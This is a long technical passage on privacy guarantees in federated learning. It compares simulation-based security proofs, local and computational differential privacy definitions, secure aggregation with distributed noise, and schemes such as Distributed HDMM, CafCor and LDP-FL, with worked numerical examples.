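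Suppose that for every client, a simulator that is not given the client's bit has an error of at most μ against every efficient test. The reports for 0 and for 1 are then both within μ of the same simulated report, so they are within 2μ of each other. If n clients all hold a 0 and their bits are changed to 1 one client at a time, each step alters a single report. A tester could generate the other reports itself by running the public randomiser, so each step changes the probability that any efficient test outputs "yes" by at most 2μ. Changing all n bits therefore changes that probability by at most 2nμ.

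Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument, after the mixed populations in between. The number of clients can grow only polynomially with the security parameter, so if μ is negligible, 2nμ is negligible too. With 10,000 clients and μ = 2^(−40), 2nμ is about two in a hundred million. The server therefore can't tell a population in which everyone is ill from one in which nobody is, so it can't estimate the share of ill clients.

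The last column below shows how many clients the server needs for a standard error of one percentage point, according to the error formula for the noisy bit.

| ε | Smallest possible simulator error | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 9,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 100,000,000 |
| 2^(−40) | 2 × 10^(−13) | 1.2 × 10^28 |

For small ε, the required number of clients grows like 1/ε², so if ε is negligible, that number eventually exceeds every polynomial. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues similarly observe in *Computational Differential Privacy* that the gain differential privacy allows an adversary is not even "cryptographically" small, and can't be if the output is to have any reasonable use.

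Secure aggregation seems to get around this by using masks. Each client's message on its own has the same distribution whatever number the client holds, yet the server recovers the sum exactly. The hybrid argument doesn't apply because the clients share their masks in pairs, so a tester studying one client's message can't generate the others independently.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, use masks to hide gradients in a system with two servers that are assumed not to collude. A mask can be as wide as the whole range of possible values without reducing accuracy, because the protocol later removes it. LDP noise stays in the report, so it has to be narrow enough that the average can still be estimated. Reports must therefore be distributed differently for different gradients, and this difference makes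 the simulation fail.

Qin and colleagues criticise earlier schemes in which a client adds the same mask to every entry of its gradient. If the entries are 3, 5 and 9 and the mask is 40, the server receives 43, 45 and 49. It can't determine any single entry, but it learns all the differences between them. A simulator that doesn't know those differences would fail, and in this case the failure reflects a real leak.

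### A trusted party that hands over the noisy reports

In the second ideal world, the trusted party collects the clients' bits, runs the randomiser on each of them and gives the server all the noisy reports. The simulator receives these reports as the server's permitted output and only has to copy them into the fake view. The real and simulated views have exactly the same distribution, so every test has an advantage of zero.

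The proof also works if the server corrupts some clients. The adversary's view then includes those clients' random choices, which the trusted party doesn't supply. But the simulator has each corrupted client's true bit and report, so it can compute whether the client flipped the bit and fill in a matching random choice.

This proof does not use ε, so it holds at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 10. It holds even if the clients add no noise, in which case the trusted party hands over the raw bits and the simulator copies them. The conclusion that the server learns nothing beyond what it was permitted to learn is correct in every case.

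*DMM* (2024), which describes a private training method for federated learning, gives the usual reading of a simulation proof, which is that the messages reveal nothing beyond the output. This is true of any protocol when the output is the complete list of messages. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes the standard guarantee as a correspondence between attacks, in which any attack on the real protocol matches one on the ideal world. When the ideal world outputs the complete list of messages, the match is exact but offers no protection. At ε = 1, a server that guesses a client's bit from its report is right 73% of the time, whether the report arrives through the real protocol or from a trusted party.

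Permissive ideal worlds are common in ordinary secure computation too. *FedRW* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets clients learn how often their training texts occur in other clients' data, so they can give duplicated texts less weight. Its basic two-party protocol reveals which texts both clients hold and how often each occurs, and the ideal functionality permits exactly that. If the clients were two hospitals, knowing that both hold the same text could itself be sensitive.

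Mironov and colleagues give an example in which repeating a protocol reveals private data, even though each run leaks nothing beyond its permitted output. Alice and Bob each hold a list of bits and securely compute the number of positions in which the lists differ. If Alice flips her first bit and runs the protocol again, the number goes up or down by one, and she learns Bob's first bit from the direction of the change. She can learn the rest of his list the same way.

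The second ideal world is still useful if a protocol does more than send reports. In *Beyond Statistical Estimation* (2024), each user randomises its data locally and sends it through a shuffler, which mixes the messages so that the server can't easily tell who sent which. The users also attach one-time keys. These steps could leak extra information, so the paper uses a simulation proof to show that the protocol matches its ideal functionality. A separate theorem bounds what the server can learn about an honest user. The local noise gives the user ε-differential privacy, and the shuffling strengthens this by an amount that depends on how many honest users are in the same group. The simulation doesn't depend on the value of ε, so the theorem is needed to show how much privacy the user gets.

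*Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (2021) splits the work in much the same way. In its ideal world, a trusted third party carries out the randomisation. The cryptography is meant to replace that party and keep clients from tampering with the result, while the paper relies on LDP to keep the client's value private.

Designers sometimes allow a noisy leak on purpose to make a secure computation more efficient. Meisingseth and Rechberger describe a line of work that does this, with the condition that the leak is a differentially private function of the inputs. The designer specifies that function as allowed leakage in the ideal world, and the simulator receives its value.

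Abadi and colleagues could repair the Starlit proof by adding the noisy bits to what the collector is allowed to see, since their definition of security already has a place for leakage. The simulator would then copy those bits instead of generating its own. The repaired theorem would be true for every ε, so readers would have to judge separately whether ε = 10 gives enough privacy. At ε = 10, if 1% of accounts have a flag of 1, a report of 1 would raise the probability that the account's flag is 1 from 1% to 99.6%.

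### Accepting a factor of e^ε

The third ideal world goes back to telling the server nothing about the client's bit, but it asks less of the simulator. The real report no longer has to be within a negligible distance of the simulated one. It is enough that for every input x and every set S of messages,

e^(−ε) · Pr[Sim ∈ S] ≤ Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim ∈ S],

where Sim is the simulated report and R is the client's randomiser.

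For any ε and any randomiser R that satisfies ε-LDP, such a simulator exists. It picks a default input, say 0, and outputs R(0). The LDP inequality for the pair x and 0 gives the upper bound, and the same inequality with the two inputs swapped gives the lower bound.

Going the other way costs a factor of two. Suppose some simulator satisfies the condition above. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

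Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S],

so R satisfies 2ε-LDP. The loss comes from comparing the two inputs through the simulator instead of directly. It can really happen. Take a client that sends an alarm with probability 20% if it is ill and 5% if it is healthy, and a simulator that sends one with probability 10%. Every real probability is within a factor of 2 of the simulated one, so the condition holds with ε = ln 2. But an alarm is four times as likely from an ill client as from a healthy one, so the randomiser satisfies LDP only at ln 4, which is 2ε.

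A simulator can also match the real report more closely than one that uses the default input. For the noisy bit at ε = 1, the output probabilities of a fair coin are within a factor of 1.86 of the real report's for either input, which corresponds to an ε of 0.62. With the default input, the factor is 2.72.

So the argument that Abadi and colleagues used is sound in this third world, but its conclusion only restates its premise. "The message satisfies ε-LDP" and "a simulator can imitate the message to within a factor of e^ε" are the same statement, up to the factor of two. A designer who proves the second from the first adds no protection and can't then call the protocol secure in the cryptographic sense.

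The rewording is of some use in explaining the guarantee. Suppose an insurer turns down any applicant who reports a 1. At ε = 1, it turns down an ill client 73% of the time. If the client's device had ignored the real bit and used the default of 0, the insurer would have turned the client down 27% of the time. The client can see how much more likely it is to be turned down if it participates honestly than if its report has nothing to do with its health. Kasiviswanathan and Smith made the same comparison in their hypothetical game with a default input, but for the adversary's beliefs instead of its messages.

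For (ε, δ)-LDP the condition needs a correction, because a few messages may violate the e^ε bound. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* handles this in a proof about shuffled reports. It replaces the client's randomiser with one that is within a small total variation distance of the original and whose output, for every input, stays within a fixed factor of a single reference distribution. That distribution doesn't depend on the client's data, so it plays the same role as the simulated report.

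### One client at a time

The analysis so far covers a single client, but the server receives reports from all of them. If the simulator must imitate all n reports without knowing any of the bits, it can run the randomiser on the default input n times. The probability ratios multiply, so the bound for the full set is e^(nε). With 10,000 clients and ε = 1, the bound is e^10,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

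A better simulator wouldn't fix this, because the server is meant to learn the share of ill clients, and that share can't be determined without any client's data. In the earlier example, where 3,000 of the 10,000 clients are ill, the server expects about 4,076 reports of 1, while a simulator that uses 0 for everyone produces about 2,689. Either count typically varies by about 44 by chance, so checking whether it exceeds 3,400 will almost always distinguish the two. A simulator whose default matched this population would fail on another.

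The third ideal world therefore has to protect one client at a time. The simulator for Alice runs the randomiser on the true bits of all the other clients and on the default for Alice. Only her report changes, so the ratio is at most e^ε however many clients there are. Bob has his own simulator, which uses Alice's true bit. Each of the 10,000 simulators gives its client the same guarantee, but they can't be merged into one that hides every client's bit.

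Groups fall in between. A simulator that hides k clients has a ratio of at most e^(kε). Mironov and colleagues note that their computational versions of differential privacy also degrade linearly as the number of records grows. For Alice's household of five at ε = 1, this bound is e^5, or about 148.

This also limits what a designer can claim about a federated system with few clients. Suppose four hospitals each send one noisy message at a client-level ε of 1. The simulator for one hospital needs the data of the other three. If the server tries to infer whether all four have seen a particular outbreak, the bound is e^4, or about 55, and LDP provides no way to reduce it to e.

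### Zero-knowledge privacy

Giving Alice's simulator everyone else's data may seem too permissive. If her relatives' data reveal something about her, the simulator can reveal it too, and the definition counts that as no loss of privacy. *Towards Privacy for Social Networks* (Gehrke, Lui and Pass, 2011) proposes a stricter definition called zero-knowledge privacy. The name comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which use a simulator to show that a verifier learns nothing except that a statement is true.

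Their simulator must also imitate, without a person's data, what an adversary learns about that person to within a factor of e^ε. But it receives only some aggregate information about everyone else, and the definition has to specify which kind, such as a random sample of the other people's records. The simulator also receives the adversary's side knowledge, so the comparison covers people the adversary already knows a lot about.

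This definition is at least as strong as differential privacy, up to the same factor of two in ε. If two datasets differ only in Alice's record, the aggregate information given to her simulator is the same for both, because it excludes her, so the simulator's output has the same distribution. The real output distribution on each dataset is within a factor of e^ε of the simulator's, so the two real distributions are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other.

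The aggregate information given to the simulator determines how much stronger the definition is. If the simulator is given all the other records, it can do what Alice's simulator did in the third ideal world, and ε-LDP is enough. If it is given only a random sample, many differentially private methods no longer qualify. A sample of 100 people out of 10,000 will contain at least one of Alice's four relatives only about 4% of the time. A simulator that relies on the sample will therefore usually have no information specific to her household, whereas a server with the relatives' noisy reports has some.

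Local noise at ε = 1 fails this stricter test because the server holds a separate report from each named client, and a simulator given 100 of them can't reproduce the reports of the other 9,900. The simulator given only the total failed for the same reason. A noisy average is much easier to imitate, because a random sample gives the average to within sampling error, and moderate noise can cover the remaining difference. To meet the definition with a small sample, a designer would have to keep the individual reports away from the server and release only the noisy aggregate.

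## Noise added inside a secure computation

Clients can keep their individual reports from the server by adding noise and then running secure aggregation. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C held 4, 9 and 2. Suppose they add random noise of 1, −2 and 2 and then mask the results as before. The server receives three masked numbers and learns only their sum, which is 16 instead of the true total of 15.

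Each client can now add far less noise than LDP would require. If 5,000 clients want Gaussian noise with a variance of 5 on their total, each adds noise with a variance of 0.001, because the variances of independent draws add up. The total is then typically off by about 2.2, but a single message is typically off by only 0.03, so anyone who saw it unmasked would know the client's bit. The clients therefore rely on the masks to hide their messages and on the noise to protect the total.

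Beimel and colleagues described this combination, in which a secure protocol computes a differentially private function. Because the masks come from short keys, the combined guarantee holds only against efficient adversaries, while the ordinary definition of differential privacy doesn't limit the adversary's computing power.

### Two computational definitions

Mironov and colleagues proposed two ways to make the allowance in 2009. Write M(D) for what the adversary sees when the clients' combined data are D, and κ for the security parameter. M satisfies IND-CDP, the indistinguishability-based version, if for every efficient test T there is a negligible function μ such that, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′,

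Pr[T(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(M(D′)) = 1] + μ(κ).

This is the usual bound, applied to efficient tests instead of to all sets of messages. Without the term μ(κ), the definition would be equivalent to ordinary ε-differential privacy. For any single output r, there is an efficient test that returns "yes" only on r, so applying the e^ε bound to all of those tests would bound the probability of every output.

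The simulation-based version, SIM-CDP, requires a second mechanism F that satisfies ordinary ε-differential privacy. For every dataset D, no efficient test may tell M(D) from F(D) with more than a negligible advantage:

| Pr[T(M(D)) = 1] − Pr[T(F(D)) = 1] | ≤ μ(κ).

Suppose a server receives a noisy total at ε = 1, along with all the clients' data encrypted under a short key it doesn't have. This output is not differentially private in the ordinary sense, because a server with unlimited time could find the key. Let F be a mechanism that releases the same kind of noisy total with an encryption of zeros. F does meet the ordinary definition at ε = 1, and no efficient test can tell the two encryptions apart.

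F must read the clients' private data to compute the noisy total. Mironov and colleagues call F a simulator, but unlike the simulators in the previous section, which had to work from permitted outputs alone, F may use all the data. It doesn't have to be efficient, but its output must satisfy the e^ε bound. Meisingseth and Rechberger point out that F is closer to an ideal functionality, since it describes what the protocol is allowed to reveal.

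SIM-CDP thus involves two comparisons. The first is between M and F on the same data, where the difference must be negligible. The second is between F's outputs on neighbouring data, where probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^ε. The argument in Starlit went wrong by applying ε to the first comparison, between a bank's real report and a simulated report made without the bank's flag.

Chaining the comparisons shows that SIM-CDP implies IND-CDP. Moving from M(D) to F(D) costs at most μ, moving from F(D) to F(D′) costs a factor of e^ε, and moving from F(D′) to M(D′) costs another μ, which the same factor multiplies:

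Pr[T(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(M(D′)) = 1] + (1 + e^ε) · μ(κ).

For a fixed ε, the last term is still negligible.

Limiting the adversary to efficient tests allows much better accuracy. Beimel and colleagues' lower bound of about √n/ε on the error of a total applies to local protocols that must withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power. *Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (2025) notes that under the computational definition, clients can use secure computation to imitate any efficient mechanism that a single trusted party could run. For two parties, Mironov and colleagues used this definition to build a protocol that estimates how many positions differ between two lists of bits, with an error that doesn't grow with the length of the lists.

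### Does IND-CDP imply SIM-CDP?

Mironov and colleagues could prove only a weaker converse. If M satisfies IND-CDP and ε grows no faster than the logarithm of κ, then every pair of neighbouring datasets has its own pair of imitations. The two are within a factor of e^ε of each other, and each is computationally indistinguishable from M's real output on its dataset.

These imitations may not combine into one F. Take three datasets D₀, D₁ and D₂, each a neighbour of the next. The theorem may give one imitation of M(D₁) when it pairs D₁ with D₀ and another when it pairs D₁ with D₂. But F must have a single distribution for D₁ that is within a factor of e^ε of its distributions for D₀, D₂ and every other neighbour of D₁.

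The general question stayed open until 2023, when Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues gave a negative answer under three cryptographic assumptions that they call "strong but plausible". In *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, they constructed a task that an IND-CDP mechanism can solve but no ordinary differentially private mechanism can.

In the basic form of the task, the dataset is a list of n bits, and the mechanism must output a program that returns 1 on the dataset and 0 on every list that differs from it in many places. Anyone with unlimited time could run the program on all possible lists and recover something close to the dataset, so no mechanism can succeed and remain private against such an adversary. An efficient adversary can try only a small fraction of the lists. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code ideally reveals no more than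 its answers do, keeps that adversary from extracting the dataset from the code. The final version of the task considers only lists with a particular hash value, and an efficient adversary can't find many of these.

This shows that IND-CDP does not imply SIM-CDP in general. If the mechanism satisfied SIM-CDP, there would be a truly private F with nearly the same output. An efficient test can check whether an output solves the task, so F would have to solve it almost as often as the mechanism does, which no truly private mechanism can do.

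Ghazi and colleagues designed the task for this purpose, and it has little to do with averaging gradients. In their 2025 survey, Meisingseth and Rechberger still list finding a more natural example as an open problem. They know of no practically relevant task that is solvable under IND-CDP but not under SIM-CDP. They suggest choosing the strongest definition that follows readily from the techniques in use.

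### When the simulator gets only the noisy output

Mironov and colleagues also define a stronger version, SIM⁺-CDP, in which the ideal world's trusted party runs an ε-differentially private mechanism on everyone's data and hands out the result. The simulator must reconstruct the adversary's whole view from that result and the corrupted parties' own inputs.

SIM⁺-CDP implies SIM-CDP, but the converse is false, because SIM-CDP limits only how much a protocol leaks, while SIM⁺-CDP also limits what it leaks. Suppose a protocol should release only a noisy total, at ε = 0.5, but a design mistake also shows the server a noisy copy of Alice's bit at ε = 0.5. The whole view is still private at ε = 1, so the protocol satisfies SIM-CDP at that level. But it isn't a secure protocol for releasing the noisy total, because no simulator can produce Alice's noisy bit from that total alone.

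The second ideal world of the previous section had the same form, but its trusted party released every noisy report. When the trusted party releases only a noisy total, the proof has to show that the protocol hides the individual messages.

### The proof for Distributed HDMM

*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to tables of statistics, such as the number of people in each age group in each region. The High-Dimensional Matrix Mechanism (HDMM) is an existing method for a trusted curator who must release many such statistics. The curator chooses a smaller or better-arranged set of measurements, described by a strategy matrix A, adds noise to them, and computes all the requested statistics from the noisy measurements. Choosing A well reduces the total error.

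In the ideal world, the clients send their records to a trusted party, and the server sends the list of questions. The trusted party pools the records, runs the ordinary HDMM and gives the server the noisy answers.

In the real protocol, the server computes A and broadcasts it. Each client counts its own records, applies A to get its measurements, and adds a small amount of noise. The clients run secure aggregation, and the server computes the answers from the noisy sum it receives.

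Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so the noise must also be a whole number. In the example with 5,000 clients, whole-number noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would almost always be zero. Each client therefore multiplies its measurements by a factor γ before adding noise. With γ = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3, where each whole-number step represents 0.01 in the original units. The server then divides the result by 100.

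The security theorem covers semi-honest adversaries and treats secure aggregation as a trusted party that outputs only the sum. Sedimo and colleagues prove it by changing the real protocol into the simulator in steps:

1. The starting point is the real protocol and the corrupted parties' view of it.
2. A simulator that holds everyone's data runs the whole protocol itself. The view has the same distribution as before.
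3. The simulator replaces the server's answers with those of the trusted party. It works backwards from them to the sum that secure aggregation would have given the server.
4. The simulator replaces the honest clients' messages with random values that add up to the right sum. (The printed proof has "corrupted clients" here, but the simulator already knows their data.)

After step 4, the simulator uses only the corrupted clients' data and the trusted party's answers. The server sees the noisy sum of the measurements but not any honest client's individual contribution.

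Step 3 needs repair. It requires the real and ideal answers to have the same distribution, which Sedimo and colleagues say holds "by definition". But their trusted party adds continuous Gaussian noise, while the clients add whole-number noise. For a single count with γ = 100, the real answer never has more than two decimal places and the ideal answer almost always does, so a test that counts decimal places can tell them apart. The trusted party in the definition should draw the same noise as the clients.

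A second mismatch arises when some clients collude with the server. Their random choices are part of the adversary's view, so the coalition knows part of the noise in the real sum. In the ideal world, the trusted party adds fresh noise that the coalition doesn't know. If half the clients collude, subtracting their noise from the real sum leaves noise with half the variance, and a test given the true total can detect this difference from the ideal world. The proof doesn't address this, but a trusted party that only adds up already noisy measurements would fix it. Neither mismatch gives the server a way to attack the protocol.

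A separate theorem supplies the privacy guarantee. It uses zero-concentrated differential privacy, a measure suited to Gaussian noise, whose parameter ρ adds up over several releases just as ε does. If one person's data can change the measurements by a distance of at most Δ, Gaussian noise with variance Δ²/(2ρ) gives a guarantee of ρ. For any δ above zero, this converts into an (ε, δ) guarantee with

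ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

A count has Δ = 1, so the variance of 5 from the earlier example gives ρ = 0.1. At δ = 10^(−6), that means ε = 2.45. If the same 5,000 clients each sent a noisy bit at ε = 2.45, the server's count would typically be off by about 23 instead of 2.2. Sedimo and colleagues calculate that using whole-number noise adds less than 10^(−85) to ρ for these settings.

As in the second ideal world, a correct simulation proof would be possible with any amount of noise, so only the privacy theorem establishes the size of ε.

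In simulations with 1,000 clients, the error matched that of a trusted curator when no clients were corrupted. Local noise gave roughly ten times the error when the design allowed for 5% corrupted clients. A run with 3,000 clients took about 8 seconds with semi-honest security and 42 seconds with protection against malicious parties.

### Who makes the noise

A client that adds part of the noise also knows that part. If n clients each add noise with variance σ²/n and c of them pool what they know with the server, the coalition can subtract its own shares. The remaining variance is

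σ² · (n − c)/n.

The colluding clients can do this while following every step of the protocol, by sharing what they know afterwards. The table uses the same example as before, with 5,000 clients, a total variance of 5 and δ = 10^(−6).

| Colluding clients | Remaining variance | ε for an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.45 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 2.59 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 3.52 |
| 4,500 | 0.5 | 8.43 |
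| 4,999 | 0.001 | 666 |

The guarantee weakens slowly at first as more clients collude, and fails when nearly all the other clients do. A client that adds full LDP noise has the same ε in every row because its guarantee doesn't depend on the other clients.

Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021) address the problem in *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* by assuming that most clients are honest and stating from the start only the weaker guarantee that the honest clients' noise supports. If half the clients add no noise, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/2 and the privacy parameter, which works much like ρ, doubles.

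Sedimo and colleagues instead increase the noise in advance. If they expect at most a fraction θ of the clients to be corrupted, each client adds 1/(1 − θ) times its normal share of the variance. The honest clients' noise is then enough by itself. Preparing for 30% corruption increases the standard deviation of the total by about 20%. (One passage of the paper misprints the formula with θ as a multiplier, which would mean no noise at all when θ is 0. The algorithm and the privacy theorem have the correct version.)

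Stevens and colleagues also use the privacy noise to help mask the gradients. Each client hides its gradient behind a long mask that it computes from a short secret and a list of small random errors. Recovering the secret from such masks is the learning-with-errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. The clients securely add up their short secrets, and the server uses that sum to remove the masks from the gradient total, except for the errors, which remain as the privacy noise. Here the simulation argument does depend on the noise, since without errors the masks would be easy to remove. But how well the gradients are hidden depends on how hard the masks are to break, which ε doesn't measure.

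In Cryptε, a 2019 system by Roy Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, two servers add the noise instead of the clients. One server works on the clients' encrypted data and the other holds the decryption key, and the design assumes that they don't collude. Both add Laplace noise to each answer, so neither can remove all of it. The answers are noisier than a trusted curator's would be, but the clients don't have to trust each other to add noise. As in Distributed HDMM, simulators reproduce each server's view from a differentially private output.

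The parties can also generate the noise inside the secure computation, so that nobody knows any of it. In *Practical Two-party Computational Differential Privacy with Active Security*, Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid implemented such a protocol for two parties, either of which may be malicious. Each draw took 0.035 to 3.5 seconds on average, depending on the network and settings. Even at the fastest rate, generating noise for a gradient with a million entries would take almost ten hours per round.

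None of this shows that a malicious client sampled its share correctly. *VDDP* (2025) addresses that problem with verifiable noise and states its guarantee as IND-CDP.

### Noise that partly cancels

Secure aggregation hides every individual message, which makes it hard for the server to reject a malicious client's harmful gradient. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) lets the server see individual messages but makes much of the noise in them cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients shares a secret seed, which both use in each round to generate the same Gaussian noise. One client adds this noise to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds noise of its own.

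Their definition, secret-based local differential privacy (SecLDP), applies the usual (ε, δ) bound to everything the clients send, given the secrets the server knows. If the server knows none, the shared noise protects every client fully. If it knows all of them, it can subtract all the shared noise, and the definition reduces to ordinary LDP. In intermediate cases, the server knows the secrets that colluding clients hold in common with honest ones.

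Suppose h honest clients each send one number. Let each client's own noise have variance a, and let the noise shared by each pair have variance b. The server's best attempt to detect a change in one client's number works as well as if that client had sent the number alone with noise of variance V, where

1/V = 1/(h·a) + (1 − 1/h)/(a + h·b).

The first term is what the server can learn from the sum, where the shared noise cancels, and the second is what it can learn from the differences between messages, where the noise remains.

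With 100 honest clients and a = b = 0.02, V is about 1. Each client gets roughly the same protection as it would from adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 under LDP. But the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with 10 under LDP. A trusted server could give the same protection by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum.

V falls to 0.91 if 10 of the 100 clients reveal their secrets to the server, and to 0.02 if 99 do, which leaves the remaining client with almost no protection. Like the masks in secure aggregation, the short seeds protect clients only against efficient adversaries.

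Allouah and colleagues combine this noise with a filter that reduces the influence of unusual messages. The error of their method, CafCor, is proportional to (f + 1)/n² for n clients of whom f are malicious, with the model size and ε held fixed. The best possible error rates are 1/n under LDP and 1/n² with a trusted server and no malicious clients. If f stays small as n grows, CafCor's error rate is close to the trusted server's.

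In tests of CafCor, 100 clients trained image classifiers and 5 of them tried to disrupt the training. CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, as good as ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with LDP reached only about 30%. When the attackers also gave the server their secrets, CafCor's accuracy on the digits fell by 8%.

These results are useful for comparing the methods, but they were obtained under weak privacy guarantees. The client-level ε was about 28 for the digits and 40 for the clothing, with δ = 10^(−4). Even at 26, the lowest value in the experiments, the bound allows probability ratios in the hundreds of billions. The tests therefore don't show that the method can train a good model at an ε near 1.

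### Definitions that change in use

Designers often cite one of the 2009 definitions and then prove something slightly different. Meisingseth and Rechberger illustrate this with a 2022 protocol that lets two servers compute a private histogram, a table of how often each value occurs. The designers chose SIM⁺-CDP because it fits a proof with an ideal functionality and gives the strongest guarantee. The original definition has δ = 0 and requires the protocol's output to have exactly the same distribution as the trusted party's, but the histogram protocol has a non-zero δ and its output distribution is only close to the trusted party's. According to the survey, the designers made both changes implicitly. *SPECIAL* (2024), a system for joint database queries, similarly replaces the original ε bound in the SIM-CDP framework with an (ε, δ) bound.

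A non-zero δ can change the guarantee a great deal. The algorithm that picks one of 10,000 people at random and publishes that person's record satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 10^(−4). A protocol that did the same would therefore pass a SIM-CDP definition that allowed this δ, but it would fail the original definition. The relations between the definitions may also change. Meisingseth and Rechberger list as an open problem whether IND-CDP is still equivalent to the version with separate imitations for each pair once δ is more than negligible.

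Requiring an exact output distribution rules out even some standard noise. The original SIM⁺-CDP requires the protocol to finish within a fixed number of steps, so it can flip at most some number k of fair coins, and the probability of any result is a multiple of 2^(−k). The noisy bit at ε = ln 3 can be generated exactly, because two coin flips are enough to give a true report with probability 3/4. At ε = 1 that probability is e/(1 + e), which is irrational, so no fixed number of flips can produce it.

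Laplace noise fails for a simpler reason, since a draw from it is a real number with infinitely many digits. Meisingseth and colleagues note that this invalidates an earlier paper's claim to achieve SIM⁺-CDP with Laplace noise, although that paper's protocol seems to satisfy a looser version of the definition. They propose a replacement, SIM*-CDP, which lets the real and ideal outputs differ as long as no efficient test can tell them apart. It also requires an efficient simulator and a stronger form of security that still holds when the protocol runs alongside others.

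## LDP-FL: from a guarantee for one weight to a guarantee for a whole model

Distributed HDMM and similar systems use cryptography to hide each client's message, so the noise only has to protect the total. *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020) relies on local noise and anonymity instead. Each client trains a model on its own data, randomises every weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) and sends the results to the server, which averages them. Sun and colleagues prove that the randomiser satisfies ε-LDP for a single weight, but they use an informal argument about anonymity to extend the guarantee to all of a model's thousands or millions of weights.

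### How the randomiser works

The client first clips each weight w to a range from c − r to c + r. It then reports one of only two values, c + rk or c − rk, where

k = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

and chooses the higher one with probability

1/2 + (w − c)/(2rk).

For one set of experiments, Sun and colleagues set c to 0 and r to 0.075. At ε = 1, k is about 2.16, so every report is either 0.162 or −0.162. A client whose weight is 0.03 sends the higher value 59% of the time and the lower value 41%, so its expected report is 0.03. The server can therefore estimate the average weight by averaging the reports.

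LDP-FL generalises an older mechanism by John Duchi and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues break into two steps. The client first rounds each weight at random to one end of its range, with probabilities chosen so that the expected result equals the original weight. It then applies randomised response to the rounded value, so each weight becomes a noisy bit.

The privacy proof follows the one for the noisy bit. The higher report has probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) when w is at the top of the range and 1/(e^ε + 1) when w is at the bottom. All other weights give a probability in between, so the ratio of the probabilities for any two weights is at most e^ε. The same argument works for the lower report with the ends swapped.

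A single report of a weight near the middle of the range has a standard deviation of about 0.162, more than twice the largest weight the range allows. Averaging over 100 clients reduces this to 0.016. The noise is proportional to r, so a range that is too wide for a layer of the model makes that layer's estimates inaccurate. Sun and colleagues therefore let the server set a separate range for each layer, based on the reports from the previous round.

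### Results on three image datasets

| Dataset | Clients | ε per weight | Rounds | Accuracy | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 1 | 10 | 96.24% | 0.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 200 | 4 | 15 | 86.26% | 1.32% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 500 | 10 | 15 | 61.46% | 1.09% |

Using a separate range for each layer improved accuracy most on CIFAR-10. At ε = 10, accuracy was 14% with a single range of −1 to 1 for the whole model and 60% with separate ranges.

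However, the CIFAR-10 result shows little about how much privacy reduces accuracy. At ε = 10, k is 1.0001 and randomised response changes only about one report in 22,000, as it did for Starlit's flags, so nearly all the noise comes from the random rounding. The experiment mainly shows that a server can train a model from one randomly rounded bit per weight.

Sun and colleagues compare their budgets with those of an earlier system by Abhishek Bhowmick and colleagues, which used ε = 500 for MNIST and ε = 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The comparison is fair only if the ε for one weight can be treated as the ε for the whole model.

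### Ten thousand weights from one client

Without further protection, the guarantee for one weight does not extend to the whole model, as Sun and colleagues recognise. They calculate the total privacy budget as Tdε for T rounds and d weights. With ε = 1, one round and 10,000 weights, the total is 10,000, which allows probability ratios as large as about 10^4343. A model with 10,000 weights is small. Even the logistic regression trained on MNIST in *FLAME* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) had 7,850.

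The bound is far from tight, but the reports together do leak information about the client's model. Suppose the server is trying to decide which of two models a client holds, and the models differ in every weight by a tenth of r, near the middle of the range. From one report, its best test has an advantage of 0.023. If it can collect all 10,000 of the client's reports, the advantage rises to about 0.98, because the weak evidence from each report accumulates, as it did for the vector of noisy features.

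The simulator for a single-weight guarantee hides one weight and uses the client's true values for the other 9,999, just as the earlier simulators could hide only one client at a time. To hide the client's dataset, a simulator has to replace all 10,000 weights.

The remedies for the feature vector need far more clients here than Sun and colleagues had, which was at most 500. If ε = 1 is split over all 10,000 weights, the two possible reports for r = 0.075 become 1,500 and −1,500, and the server needs about 8.5 billion clients to match the accuracy it got from 100 clients at ε = 1 per weight. If each client instead reports one randomly chosen weight, the server needs about a million clients.

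*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), a survey that Sun co-wrote, criticises an earlier system by Shokri and colleagues because its privacy bounds were per parameter, and with so many parameters they gave no meaningful guarantee.

### Parameter shuffling

LDP-FL is designed to stop the server from telling which reports came from the same client. The client splits its randomised model into separate weights and labels each with its position in the network, so the server can still average the reports for each position. For every weight, the client draws a random delay between zero and an agreed maximum, waits that long, and sends the weight through an anonymous channel such as a VPN or Tor. Faster clients first wait for the slowest one, so that everyone's messages arrive over the same period.

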